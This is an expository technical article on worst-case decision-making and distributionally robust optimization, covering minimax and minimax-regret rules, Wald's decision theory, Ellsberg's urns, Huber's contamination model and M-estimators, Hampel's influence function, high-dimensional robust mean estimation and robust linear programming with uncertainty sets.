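# Worst-case statistics and distributionally robust optimization, from Huber's estimators to group-robust training

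## Deciding when the probabilities are uncertain

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, an estimate or a predictive model when the exact probabilities are unknown. The user specifies a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, then finds each option's highest average loss across the set and chooses the option for which that loss is lowest. The idea has roots in mathematical statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine learning researchers later adopted it to train models that must work on data unlike their training data.

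### Loss, risk and the data at hand

A commuter must decide how many minutes before a meeting to leave home. The *loss* is one point for each minute of waiting at the other end and two for each minute of lateness. It depends on the decision and on the length of the journey, which the commuter can't control. The *risk* of a decision is its expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible journey lengths, weighted by probability.

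The commuter does not know those probabilities but has last week's journey times: 20, 20, 25, 25 and 35 minutes. Leaving 25 minutes ahead would have given losses of 5, 5, 0, 0 and 20 points, an average of 6. No other departure time does better on those five days (20 and 35 minutes both average 10). Choosing the option with the lowest average loss on past data is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Much of machine learning works this way, with the model's adjustable numbers in place of the departure time and training examples in place of journeys.

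Then roadworks add 15 minutes to every trip. Leaving 25 minutes ahead now incurs an average penalty of 30 points instead of 6. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one encountered in use. Even without roadworks, five journeys provide little evidence for a forecast. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that decisions tuned to one distribution can be sensitive to errors in it. Different research communities call this problem the optimizer's curse, optimization bias or overfitting.

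### Three rules for one table

Suppose the organiser of a village fête can use an open field, hire a marquee or book the village hall. The table gives the loss in hundreds of pounds for each kind of weather. The hall does slightly better in a storm because people have nowhere else to go.

| | Dry | Showers | Storm | Expected loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0 | 6 | 14 | **3.2** | 14 | 7 |
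| Marquee | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.2 | 9 | **3** |
| Hall | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 | **8** | 8 |

An organiser who trusts a forecast of 60% dry, 30% showers and 10% storm can minimize expected loss, which means choosing the field. *Minimax* ignores the forecast and chooses the row with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the hall. *Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, first subtracts the lowest loss in each column (0, 5 and 7 here) from every entry in that column. The result is the regret, or how much worse each choice is than the best choice in hindsight. The rule then chooses the row with the smallest maximum regret, which is the marquee, with regrets of 3, 0 and 2.

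Expected loss is only as accurate as the forecast used to calculate it. If dry weather stays twice as likely as showers, the marquee has a lower expected loss than the field once the chance of a storm exceeds 25%. Minimax requires no forecast, but a single large loss can determine the choice, however unlikely that loss is. Here the organiser accepts an expected loss of 7.9 rather than 3.2 to cap the loss at 8 rather than 14.

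Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, since adding an option that would not be chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose the organiser has a fourth option, an outdoor concert that makes a profit of 5 in dry weather and loses 30 otherwise. Its worst regret is 25, so the organiser would not choose it under this rule. But the best result in dry weather is now a profit of 5, which raises the marquee's worst regret to 8 and leaves the field's at 7. The organiser should therefore switch from the marquee to the field. Expected loss and minimax don't have this problem, since each option's score depends only on its own results.

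### The game against nature

Minimax entered statistics through Abraham Wald of Columbia University. His 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules, and treated hypothesis testing and estimation as cases of one decision problem. The full theory came in a book, Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*. There the statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to some class, and chooses a *decision function*, which fixes in advance what to do after every possible set of observations. In one of his examples a buyer inspects a sample from a lot of goods and accepts or rejects the whole. The unknown share of defective items determines the distribution of the sample, so the risk of any inspection rule varies with that share. (Wald also counted the cost of collecting observations as part of the risk.)

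How good a decision rule looks depends on the class of distributions considered. Wald compared two ways of judging from nine readings whether an unknown mean is below zero, one using the sample average and the other the sample median. If the readings are normally distributed, the average is never worse and sometimes better. This result holds only for normal distributions, and Peter Huber's later work on contaminated data starts from its failure for other distributions.

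Wald interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in John von Neumann's sense. The experimenter picks the decision function, "Nature" picks the true distribution, and the experimenter's loss is the risk. He admitted that the analogy is incomplete, since "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" anything. But because the experimenter does not know the true distribution, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if an adversary had chosen it.

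In such a game the order of moves can matter. Suppose an opponent chooses the weather for the fête. If the organiser books first and the opponent sees the booking, the organiser can limit the loss to 8 at best, by booking the hall. If the opponent chooses first and the organiser sees the weather before booking, the organiser's smallest possible loss is 0, 5 or 7, depending on the weather, so the opponent picks a storm and the organiser loses 7. Either player therefore does one unit better by moving second.

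Randomizing closes the gap. If the organiser chooses the hall with probability 80% and the marquee with probability 20%, the expected loss is 7.0 in dry weather and 7.4 in showers or a storm, so it never exceeds 7.4. If the opponent chooses showers with probability 40% and a storm with probability 60%, the expected loss is 7.4 for the hall or the marquee and 10.8 for the field, so no booking brings it below 7.4. Because the two bounds are equal, neither side gains by learning the other's probabilities.

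That pair of choices is a *saddle point*, meaning that the decision and the distribution are each a best reply to the other. The 40/60 mixture is the *least favourable distribution* because the best booking against it costs 7.4, and the best booking against any other odds costs no more than that.

Von Neumann proved that a saddle point in randomized choices always exists when both sides have finitely many options. One may not exist when the options are infinite. Wald's counterexample is a game in which each player names a positive whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever moves second wins, with or without randomizing. Much of Wald's book establishes conditions that rule out such games.

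Saddle points also help in calculating minimax decisions. One can guess a distribution over the possible truths and find the decision with the lowest average risk under it. If that decision's worst risk is no higher than this average, the decision is minimax and the guessed distribution is least favourable.

### Unknown odds

None of this shows that anyone *should* reason from the worst case. One argument for doing so begins with the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished "risk", where numerical probabilities apply, from "uncertainty", where they do not. (Statisticians use "risk" differently, to mean expected loss.) In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) describes Knight's view as being that numerical probabilities do not apply when the decision-maker does not know the relevant frequencies, or when the event is in some sense unique.

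A strong objection to Knight is that people often bet on unique events, and the odds they accept reveal their probabilities. Savage made this precise in 1954 by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy seven postulates behaves as if maximizing expected utility under a single subjective probability distribution. If rationality requires these postulates, a rational person never faces uncertainty in Knight's sense.

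Daniel Ellsberg looked for reasonable people who would violate Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from urn A either way. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits both preferences. Preferring A when betting on red implies that the chance of red from B is below one half, and preferring A when betting on black implies the same for black, but the two chances must sum to one.

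A second version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow wins either way. These preferences therefore violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a payoff common to both bets should not affect the choice between them.

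Minimax over outcomes does not explain the pattern either. The worst outcome of every bet here is $0, so minimax would leave people indifferent. Ellsberg observed that none of the familiar criteria matched the choices. A worst case over *distributions* does match them. Suppose someone thinks urn B holds between 30 and 70 red balls. A bet on either colour from B is then worth at least $30 on average, while a bet on A is worth exactly $50 on average. This is the same calculation as DRO, with gains in place of losses.

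Ellsberg tested this informally by putting hypothetical bets to economists and statisticians at seminars. Some, including Savage by Ellsberg's account, kept their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the postulates. Laboratory studies from the 1960s onwards found that the pattern was systematic. But a minority of people prefer the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

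### Axioms for the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the behaviour a foundation comparable to Savage's. They consider *acts*, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state. They impose six conditions on how a person ranks acts, four of which are standard. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, which rules out acts infinitely better than others. An act that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high overall. The person must not be indifferent among all acts.

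The other two carry the argument:

- **Certainty-independence.** If a person prefers act f to act g, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with a constant act, one that gives the same lottery in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f.

Ordinary expected utility requires the first condition to hold for mixtures with *any* act. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or black from urn B. The chance of winning is then exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge. If the two bets are equally attractive, full independence makes the hedge no more attractive than either bet, while the weaker condition and uncertainty aversion together allow the hedge to be preferred.

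The theorem states that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the person ranks each act f by

min over P ∈ C of E_P[u(f)].

The set C is unique. Maximizing the smallest expected utility is the same as minimizing the largest expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that if C is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, their axioms imply Wald's criterion.

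The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The theorem derives C from a person's preferences. It does not identify the distributions that the evidence leaves open, or show that they must be the same set as C. It also assumes uncertainty aversion, which Ellsberg's minority rejects.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian who is uncertain about the distribution assigns probabilities to the candidates, averages them with those probabilities as weights, and minimizes expected loss under the result. For urn B, someone with no reason to favour either colour gets an even chance of red, so a bet on B is worth $50, the same as a bet on A.

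Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices". He argued that careful study of *admissibility* leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every distribution and better under at least one. Wald himself had proved that, under general conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior weighting of the distributions or is a limit of such rules. So a person who follows an admissible minimax rule acts as if they believed some prior, typically the least favourable one. The organiser who draws lots between hall and marquee behaves like someone who puts the chance of a storm at 60% and rules out a dry day, which is very hard to defend given a reliable forecast of 10%.

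The objection is much weaker without a reliable forecast. Wald recommended minimax when the prior does not exist or is unknown, and any error in the weights carries over into a Bayesian average. For example, averaging does not protect a commuter against roadworks if the commuter gave them zero weight.

Ellsberg proposed a middle course, scoring each option by a weighted average of its expected value under the best available estimate and its lowest expected value over the set of reasonable distributions. The more one trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. This average is the option's worst-case expected value over a smaller set, in which every distribution is a mixture of the estimate and one of the reasonable distributions. Huber's contamination neighbourhoods have the same form.

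### The general formula

Kuhn and colleagues write the DRO problem as

min over x of sup over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

Here x is the decision, Z the uncertain quantity, ℓ the loss, and E_P the average when Z follows the distribution P. The *ambiguity set* 𝒫 contains the distributions the user wants protection against, and "sup" is the largest value over that set (or the least upper bound, if there is no largest). The survey traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of an inventory problem.

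If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the sup has no effect and the problem is to minimize expected loss under that distribution. If that distribution is the training sample, with equal weight on each example, the problem is ERM.

At the other extreme, let 𝒫 contain every distribution on some region 𝒵 of possible values of Z. An average can never exceed the largest value it averages, so the worst expected loss is at most the largest loss in the region. A distribution that puts all its probability on one point z has expected loss ℓ(x, z), so the worst expected loss is also at least that large, for every z. The two are therefore equal and the problem becomes

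min over x of sup over z ∈ 𝒵 of ℓ(x, z),

in which probabilities no longer appear. This is robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as potentially too conservative in practice because it treats every value in the region alike.

In an intermediate version of the fête example, dry weather is still twice as likely as showers, but the chance of a storm can be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Each entry below is the largest expected loss over all probabilities that meet these conditions.

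| Ambiguity set | Field | Marquee | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast alone (10% storm) | **3.2** | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Storm between 10% and 40% | 6.8 | **5.8** | 7.9 |
| Every distribution over the weather | 14 | 9 | **8** |

The losses are the same throughout, but the best booking changes with the ambiguity set. Many ambiguity sets contain all distributions within an adjustable distance, the *radius*, of a *nominal distribution*, usually that of the data sample. A radius of zero gives ERM. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and the sample distribution approaches the true one, the DRO problem eventually becomes ordinary minimization of expected loss under the true distribution.

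## Huber's contamination model and the estimators it leads to

Wald's preference for the average over the median depended on the assumption that the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Real readings never follow it exactly, and in the 1950s George Box and John Tukey found that even slight departures from it did great harm to the performance of some standard procedures. Parts of the statistical literature had suggested that moderate departures did little harm.

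### Slight departures, large errors

Box tested rubber and plastics for Imperial Chemical Industries, and he doubted that their breaking strengths could be normally distributed, since a sample breaks at its weakest point. Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that his 1953 paper contrasted tests that compare means, which work fairly well on non-normal data, with tests that compare variances, which do not. That paper was the first to use the word "robust" for a procedure insensitive to violations of its assumptions.

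*Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion* (Boos and Brownie, 2004) quantifies the problem for a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time when the variances are equal. If the data have a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 5, compared with 3 for normal data, the false alarm rate in large samples is 12.2% when comparing two variances and 31.5% when comparing five. Statisticians often ran such a test to check whether it was safe to compare means, which Box likened to "putting to sea in a rowing boat" to see if an ocean liner could leave port.

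Tukey's 1960 example is more alarming because nobody would notice the fault in the data. He mixed normal readings with a small fraction of readings three times as spread out. On purely normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation as a measure of spread. But Hampel (1973) reports in *Robust Estimation* that the ranking reverses once 0.18% of the readings come from the wider distribution. At 10%, the ordinary mean has an efficiency of about 70% and no real advantage over the median. Hampel also collected estimates of how often data from seismograms, clinics and factories are plainly wrong, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception".

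Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gives some reasons why deleting the outliers and then proceeding as usual is harder than it sounds. Outliers are difficult to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to measure them from, and several together can mask one another so that none stands out.

### The model and the M-estimators

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, remembers finding Tukey's unpublished papers in the coffee room of Berkeley's statistics department. In 1964 he turned Tukey's problem into a game of Wald's kind. His *contamination model* is

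F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, centred on the quantity to be estimated. Each reading comes from Φ with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε, and the statistician knows nothing about H. The set of all such F is an ambiguity set with nominal distribution Φ and radius ε. It describes flaws in the data, whereas DRO is more often used to guard against changes that occur after the data are collected.

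Huber looked for the best *M-estimator*. An M-estimate of the centre is the value T that minimizes

Σ ρ(xᵢ − T)

for some chosen function ρ. Taking ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures how hard a reading at distance t pulls on the estimate, which settles where the pulls cancel. With the mean, the pull grows with distance without limit. With the median, every reading pulls equally hard. Huber's compromise, the *Huber loss*, is

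ρ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 for |t| > k,

so that ψ(t) equals t up to the cut-off k and stays at k (or −k) beyond it.

Hampel illustrates the difference with a data set from 1905, the extra hours of sleep that ten patients got from one drug compared with another. Nine of the figures lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, but seven of the ten patients gained less than that. The median is 1.30, and a version of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. If a misplaced decimal point turned 4.6 into 46, the mean would rise to 5.72, but the median would still be 1.30.

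### Worst-case variance

In large samples an M-estimate based on n readings has a variance of about V/n, where

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

and both averages are under F. (This assumes that F is symmetric, so that the contamination does not also shift the estimate.) The numerator measures how much the pulls vary from reading to reading. The denominator measures how quickly they change as T moves, and therefore how firmly they hold it in place.

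For the mean, ψ(t) = t and ψ′ = 1, so V is the variance of the contaminated data, (1 − ε) + εE_H[x²]. If 5% of readings have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, V rises from 1 to 5.95. With a standard deviation of 100 it is about 501, and it grows without limit as that standard deviation increases.

Now suppose that ψ never decreases and never exceeds k in size. The contamination can then add at most εk² to the numerator, and it cannot push the denominator below what the normal readings contribute. So

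V ≤ [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′]]².

With Huber's ψ, any symmetric H with all its mass outside the interval from −k to k reaches this bound, because ψ² = k² and ψ′ = 0 there.

### The saddle point

Many functions ψ are bounded, and picking the best of them requires the other side of the game. For a distribution F with density f, no M-estimator can have V below 1/I(F), where

I(F) = E[(f′/f)²]

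is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely data from F locate the centre. The maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the centre that makes the observed data most probable, has ψ = −f′/f and attains this limit. An opponent should therefore choose the distribution with the least Fisher information. Huber showed that its density is

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k, and (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

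where φ is the normal density. The curve is normal in the middle, with exponential tails.

It is easy to check that f₀ and Huber's estimator are best replies to each other. Working out −f₀′/f₀ gives x in the middle and ±k in the tails, which is Huber's ψ. Huber's estimator is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimator for f₀, and no other M-estimator does better against it. In the other direction, f₀ coincides with (1 − ε)φ in the middle, so all its contamination lies outside the interval from −k to k, where it does Huber's estimator the most harm. The pair is a saddle point, and f₀ is the least favourable distribution. The total probability under f₀ must be 1, which ties the cut-off to the contamination rate:

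2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05 the solution is k ≈ 1.398. Under the standard normal distribution E[ψ²] is then 0.735 and E[ψ′] is 0.838, so the worst-case variance is

(0.95 × 0.735 + 0.05 × 1.398²) / (0.95 × 0.838)² ≈ 1.256.

On clean data the same estimator has a variance of 0.735/0.838² ≈ 1.047, so it needs about 5% more readings than the mean for the same precision. The median's variance is 1/(4f(0)²), which is 1.571 on clean data and rises to 1.740 when the contamination lies away from the centre, so that f(0) = 0.95φ(0).

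The exponential tails of f₀ are lighter than one might expect from an adversary who can choose any contamination. At ε = 0.05, nearly four fifths of the contamination in f₀ lies between 2 and 4 standard deviations from the centre. A reading 50 standard deviations out affects Huber's estimator no more than one at 3. The hardest errors to handle are those that resemble ordinary variation, because another estimator could more easily identify the extreme ones.

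This shape depends on the normal core. In *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, Collins and Wiens (1985) note that Huber's exponential tails follow when the core density is strongly unimodal (its logarithm is concave), and they work out the case where it is not.

### Bias, where the median wins

If the errors all fall on one side, as with an instrument that sometimes sticks at a high reading, they bias the estimate in that direction, and more data will not remove the bias. Huber treated this as a separate problem and found that the median has the smallest possible maximum bias.

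When all the contamination lies far to the right, the median of the mixture is the point b at which (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. For ε = 0.05, b is 0.066 standard deviations. Loh proves that no estimator has a smaller worst-case error, at least among estimators that shift by c when every reading shifts by c. The contamination set contains two distributions of the same shape, one centred at b and the other at −b. Any such estimator gives answers 2b apart on the two. But the normal readings are centred at zero in both, so the estimator must be wrong by at least b on one of them.

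The table gives the results for ε = 0.05. The Huber estimator's bias is the value at which the pull of the outliers, εk, balances that of the normal readings.

| Estimator | Variance, clean data | Worst variance, symmetric contamination | Worst bias, any contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **1.000** | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.398 | 1.047 | **1.256** | 0.088 |
| Median | 1.571 | 1.740 | **0.066** |

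Even within Huber's framework, which estimator is most robust depends on the kind of error the opponent is trying to cause.

### How much the assumptions matter

Symmetry is the most doubtful assumption, since errors need not fall evenly on both sides. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated 10,000 samples in which every outlier lay at 4 standard deviations, and computed 95% confidence intervals from Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. With 5% contamination, the intervals contained the true value 92% of the time for 20 readings but only 82% for 200, because the intervals shrank around the wrong value as the sample grew. With 10% contamination and 200 readings, they contained the true value 39% of the time.

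They solved this by allowing any H, symmetric or not, and minimizing the worst-case length of an interval that accounts for both bias and variance. In every case they computed, a Huber estimator was still almost indistinguishable from the best one, but its cut-off k had to be smaller than the one Huber chose. For 95% intervals at ε = 0.05, the cut-off is 1.158 with 20 readings and 0.552 with 500. As the sample grows, random error shrinks but bias remains, so the best estimator moves towards the median.

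The model also assumes that the spread of the good readings is known, since k is in units of their standard deviation. In practice analysts have to estimate it robustly, for example from the median distance of the readings from their median. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, warns that a badly chosen value can greatly reduce efficiency. According to the lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)*, Li and Zamar solved the minimax variance problem with unknown scale in 1991.

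The contamination rate ε is also unknown, but this matters little for the variance. Setting k for 5% contamination when the true rate is 10% gives a worst-case variance of 1.51, compared with 1.49 for the best possible k. Not knowing ε matters more for honest confidence intervals, because their length has to allow for a bias that grows with ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) traces the computational difficulty of building honest confidence sets in many dimensions to not knowing the contamination rate.

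In 1968 Huber built on his robust test between two hypotheses to derive an exact result that does not rely on large samples. Fraiman and colleagues describe the problem as choosing an interval of fixed length to minimize the larger of the probabilities of missing the true value on the left or on the right. Hampel notes that for normal data the solutions are again Huber estimators.

The optimal estimator depends on the ambiguity set. Suppose the cumulative distribution may differ from the normal one by up to ε at every point, which also allows for rounding and other small distortions. The optimal ψ is still linear at moderate distances and constant in the tails, but near zero it follows a tangent curve. Huber's solution covered ε up to about 0.03, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) extended it to larger values.

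### Hampel's alternative

Huber's derivation uses the special features of one problem, and it is not obvious how to repeat it for, say, a correlation. Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis offered an approach that applies to almost any estimator. Instead of fixing a set of distributions and solving for the worst, he measured how an estimator T responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a point x. The *influence function* is

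IF(x; T, F) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ puts all its probability on x. For the mean of data centred on zero this is just x, so one reading can have unlimited influence. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x − T) divided by E[ψ′], so a bounded ψ gives bounded influence. Hampel called the largest absolute value of the influence function the *gross-error sensitivity*. On normal data it is 1.669 for the Huber estimator with k = 1.398 and 1.253 for the median, which is the lowest value any M-estimator of location can have.

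The influence function describes only small contamination, so Hampel paired it with the *breakdown point*, the fraction of bad readings at which an estimator becomes completely unreliable. The breakdown point is zero for the mean, 10% for a mean that discards the top and bottom tenths of the data, and 50% for the median. It cannot exceed 50% for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data. Huber thought some statisticians later overemphasized this number, and that insisting on a breakdown point near 50% without thinking was as foolish as using a procedure with one below 5%.

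The two theories largely agree. For small ε, the maximum bias is roughly ε times the gross-error sensitivity, so minimizing either one gives the median. For the median at ε = 0.05, this approximation gives 0.063, close to the exact value of 0.066. At ε = 0.25 it is much too low, at 0.31 against 0.43. Hampel also looked for the M-estimator with the smallest variance on clean normal data, subject to a limit on sensitivity. This is again Huber's estimator, with k depending on the limit.

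*Optimally Bounding the GES* shows why. For any nondecreasing ψ,

worst variance = (clean variance)/(1 − ε) + ε(sensitivity)²/(1 − ε)².

At ε = 0.05 the two terms for Huber's estimator are 1.102 and 0.154, which add up to the 1.256 found earlier. Huber's minimax problem is therefore Hampel's problem with a penalty in place of a limit. The notes describe Hampel's version as having deep statistical meaning and Huber's as only "a nice mathematical elaboration", which seems too harsh. The user has to choose one number in both theories, and the share of bad data is probably easier to guess than the tolerable sensitivity.

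In practice, Huber's and Hampel's approaches differ in how they treat distant outliers. Hampel favoured functions ψ that rise, level off and then return smoothly to zero, so that a wildly wrong reading has no effect. In 1970–71 he, Huber, Tukey and others at Princeton compared about 70 estimators by simulation. Huber's did well, but lost efficiency compared with the returning kind when there were outliers far from the rest of the data. This loss comes from planning for the worst case. At ε = 0.05 Huber's estimator has a variance of 1.256 whenever the bad readings lie symmetrically beyond the cut-off, however obvious they are, whereas someone who could identify and remove them would get 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053. However, the returning estimators have non-convex loss functions, so the minimum is harder to find.

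### Many dimensions

The problem is largely solved for a single quantity, but the obvious extensions fail on modern data sets, which often record thousands of quantities at once. Suppose we want to estimate the means of d measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the median of each measurement separately is fast, but an opponent who places 5% of the points far out along the diagonal can shift every median by 0.066. With d = 10,000 the total error is then 6.6, and in general it grows like ε√d.

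Loh describes an estimator that avoids this, the *Tukey median*. It scores each candidate centre by the smallest number of data points on one side of any plane through it, and picks the candidate with the highest score. For normal data its error is of order ε + √(d/n), so the part due to contamination, ε, does not grow with the dimension d. But the computing time grows like n^(d−1), so 100 points in 10 dimensions would need roughly 10¹⁸ steps.

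For decades, statisticians had to choose between accurate estimators and ones they could compute. Starting in 2016, Ilias Diakonikolas and others found algorithms that compute accurate estimates, even against a stronger opponent who sees the whole sample before altering a fraction ε of it.

Their *filtering algorithm* uses the fact that outliers that move the mean far also raise the variance. If 5% of the points are to shift the mean by 1 in some direction, they must lie 20 units away on average, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 20. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes points that lie suspiciously far out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. Any outliers that remain can shift the mean only slightly. For normal data the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), with a sample size of order d log d.

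Many later methods give suspect points less weight instead of deleting them, as *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) reports that simple reweighting schemes are fast and accurate, even though finding good weights is a non-convex problem, where a simple search could get stuck. The same paper notes that a multivariate version of the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error rate under weaker assumptions than normality, but has no known polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem size).

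A robust mean can also be used to compute other estimates. Many models learn by repeatedly averaging gradients, the directions in which each training example would adjust the model's parameters. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) replaces the plain average with a robust one, which limits the influence of contaminated examples at each step. For linear regression with standard normal inputs, *RobustLDS* (2026) cites a 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues that also uses robust mean estimation and gets within order ε of the true coefficients in almost linear time.

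Some gaps between what is possible in principle and what can be computed in practice may be permanent. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list robust estimation among the problems where such gaps have appeared. Much of the evidence concerns algorithms that access the data only by querying noisy averages. Researchers have proved that, for many problems, these algorithms need an enormous number of queries. But Maleki and colleagues caution that such results can be too pessimistic. In at least one other problem, other efficient methods succeed with far less data than the averages-only limit suggests.

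No algorithm can remove the bias under Huber's model. The median's bias of 0.066 is the same for a hundred readings or a billion, and *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) points out that the model rules out convergence to the true mean, covariance or regression coefficients even when the good data are exactly normal. Removing the bias requires stronger assumptions about the contamination. Some recent work assumes, for example, that bad readings are ordinary ones with a shifted mean, which gives up part of the protection against arbitrary errors that Huber's model was designed to provide.

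## Uncertainty sets in robust optimization

In Huber's model, an opponent corrupts the data used to compute an estimate. Engineers and planners often already have their estimates and must use them in a calculation that treats them as exact. Robust optimization replaces these uncertain numbers with an *uncertainty set* of possible values and looks for the best decision that works for every value in the set.

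### Small errors in a linear program

A *linear program* chooses quantities to minimize a cost or maximize a profit, where the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. For example, a bakery chooses how many batches of bread, cakes and pies to bake each week. If a batch takes 1, 2 and 1.5 hours of oven time respectively, and the oven is free for 88 hours, one limit is

x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5x₃ ≤ 88.

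The coefficients 1, 2 and 1.5 are estimates. The best plan usually reaches some of the limits exactly, which leaves no room for error in these estimates.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) gives a severe example of this from PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints in the public NETLIB collection of test problems. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387. Its coefficients include −15.79081 and −84.644257, which probably describe some technical process and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. If the coefficients are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall short by 104.9, or about 450% of the required value.

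The constraint is sensitive to small errors because large terms nearly cancel at the optimal solution. One term with an exact coefficient adds 104,958 to the sum, and the uncertain terms subtract about 104,935, leaving the required 23. A 0.1% error in 104,935 is about 105, more than four times that requirement. Even when the uncertain coefficients varied independently and at random by up to 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, and 18% of the time the sum fell short by more than 150% of the required value.

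In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems to see how often small data errors make the usual solutions violate constraints. They treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equality constraints as exact, and everything else as uncertain. With errors of only 0.01%, the usual solutions to 13 problems violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of the 13, the violation exceeded 100%, and one constraint in PILOT4 was violated by 210,000%. Yet in every problem, requiring the solution to withstand errors of 0.1% made the objective less than 1% worse. Presumably these problems have many solutions that are nearly as good as the best one, and a solver that ignores errors does not favor the safer ones.

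### The robust counterpart

Ben-Tal and colleagues base the method on three assumptions. The planner fixes every decision before learning the true data. The planner is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in the uncertainty set U. The constraints are hard, meaning the planner can't tolerate any violation while the data are in U.

An acceptable decision must therefore satisfy every constraint for all data in U. The *robust counterpart* finds the one with the lowest guaranteed cost:

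min over x and t of t, subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for all (c, A, b) ∈ U.

Here c contains the costs, A the constraint coefficients and b the limits, and t is an upper bound on the total cost.

Real problems often break these assumptions. For example, a factory may be able to adjust next month's production after seeing this month's demand. Such decisions are functions of the data, and the problem is usually too hard to solve unless the planner restricts those functions to a simple form, such as linear functions. The robust counterpart also gives no guarantee for data just outside U. A "globalized" version limits how fast constraint violations can grow as the data move away from U.

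### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

In a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, suppose the true value of each coefficient is aⱼ + zⱼâⱼ, where aⱼ is the estimate, âⱼ is the size of a large error and zⱼ is unknown. The constraint holds for every z in a set exactly when it holds for the worst z, so the planner must leave room for a *protection term*, the largest value of Σ zⱼâⱼxⱼ over the set. With dⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ|, the three best-known sets give the following protection terms.

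| Set | Values of z allowed | Protection term | Problem to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | each zⱼ from −1 to 1 | Σ dⱼ | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | Σ zⱼ² ≤ Ω² | Ω√(Σ dⱼ²) | Second-order cone program |
| Budget | each zⱼ from −1 to 1, with sizes that sum to at most Γ | Sum of the Γ largest dⱼ | Linear program |

The box uncertainty set dates to 1973, when Allen Soyster let each column of the coefficient matrix vary within its own convex set. He showed that the resulting problem is a linear program with every coefficient at its largest possible value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this approach "extremely conservative" in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. By their later count, only two publications took up the subject in the next two decades.

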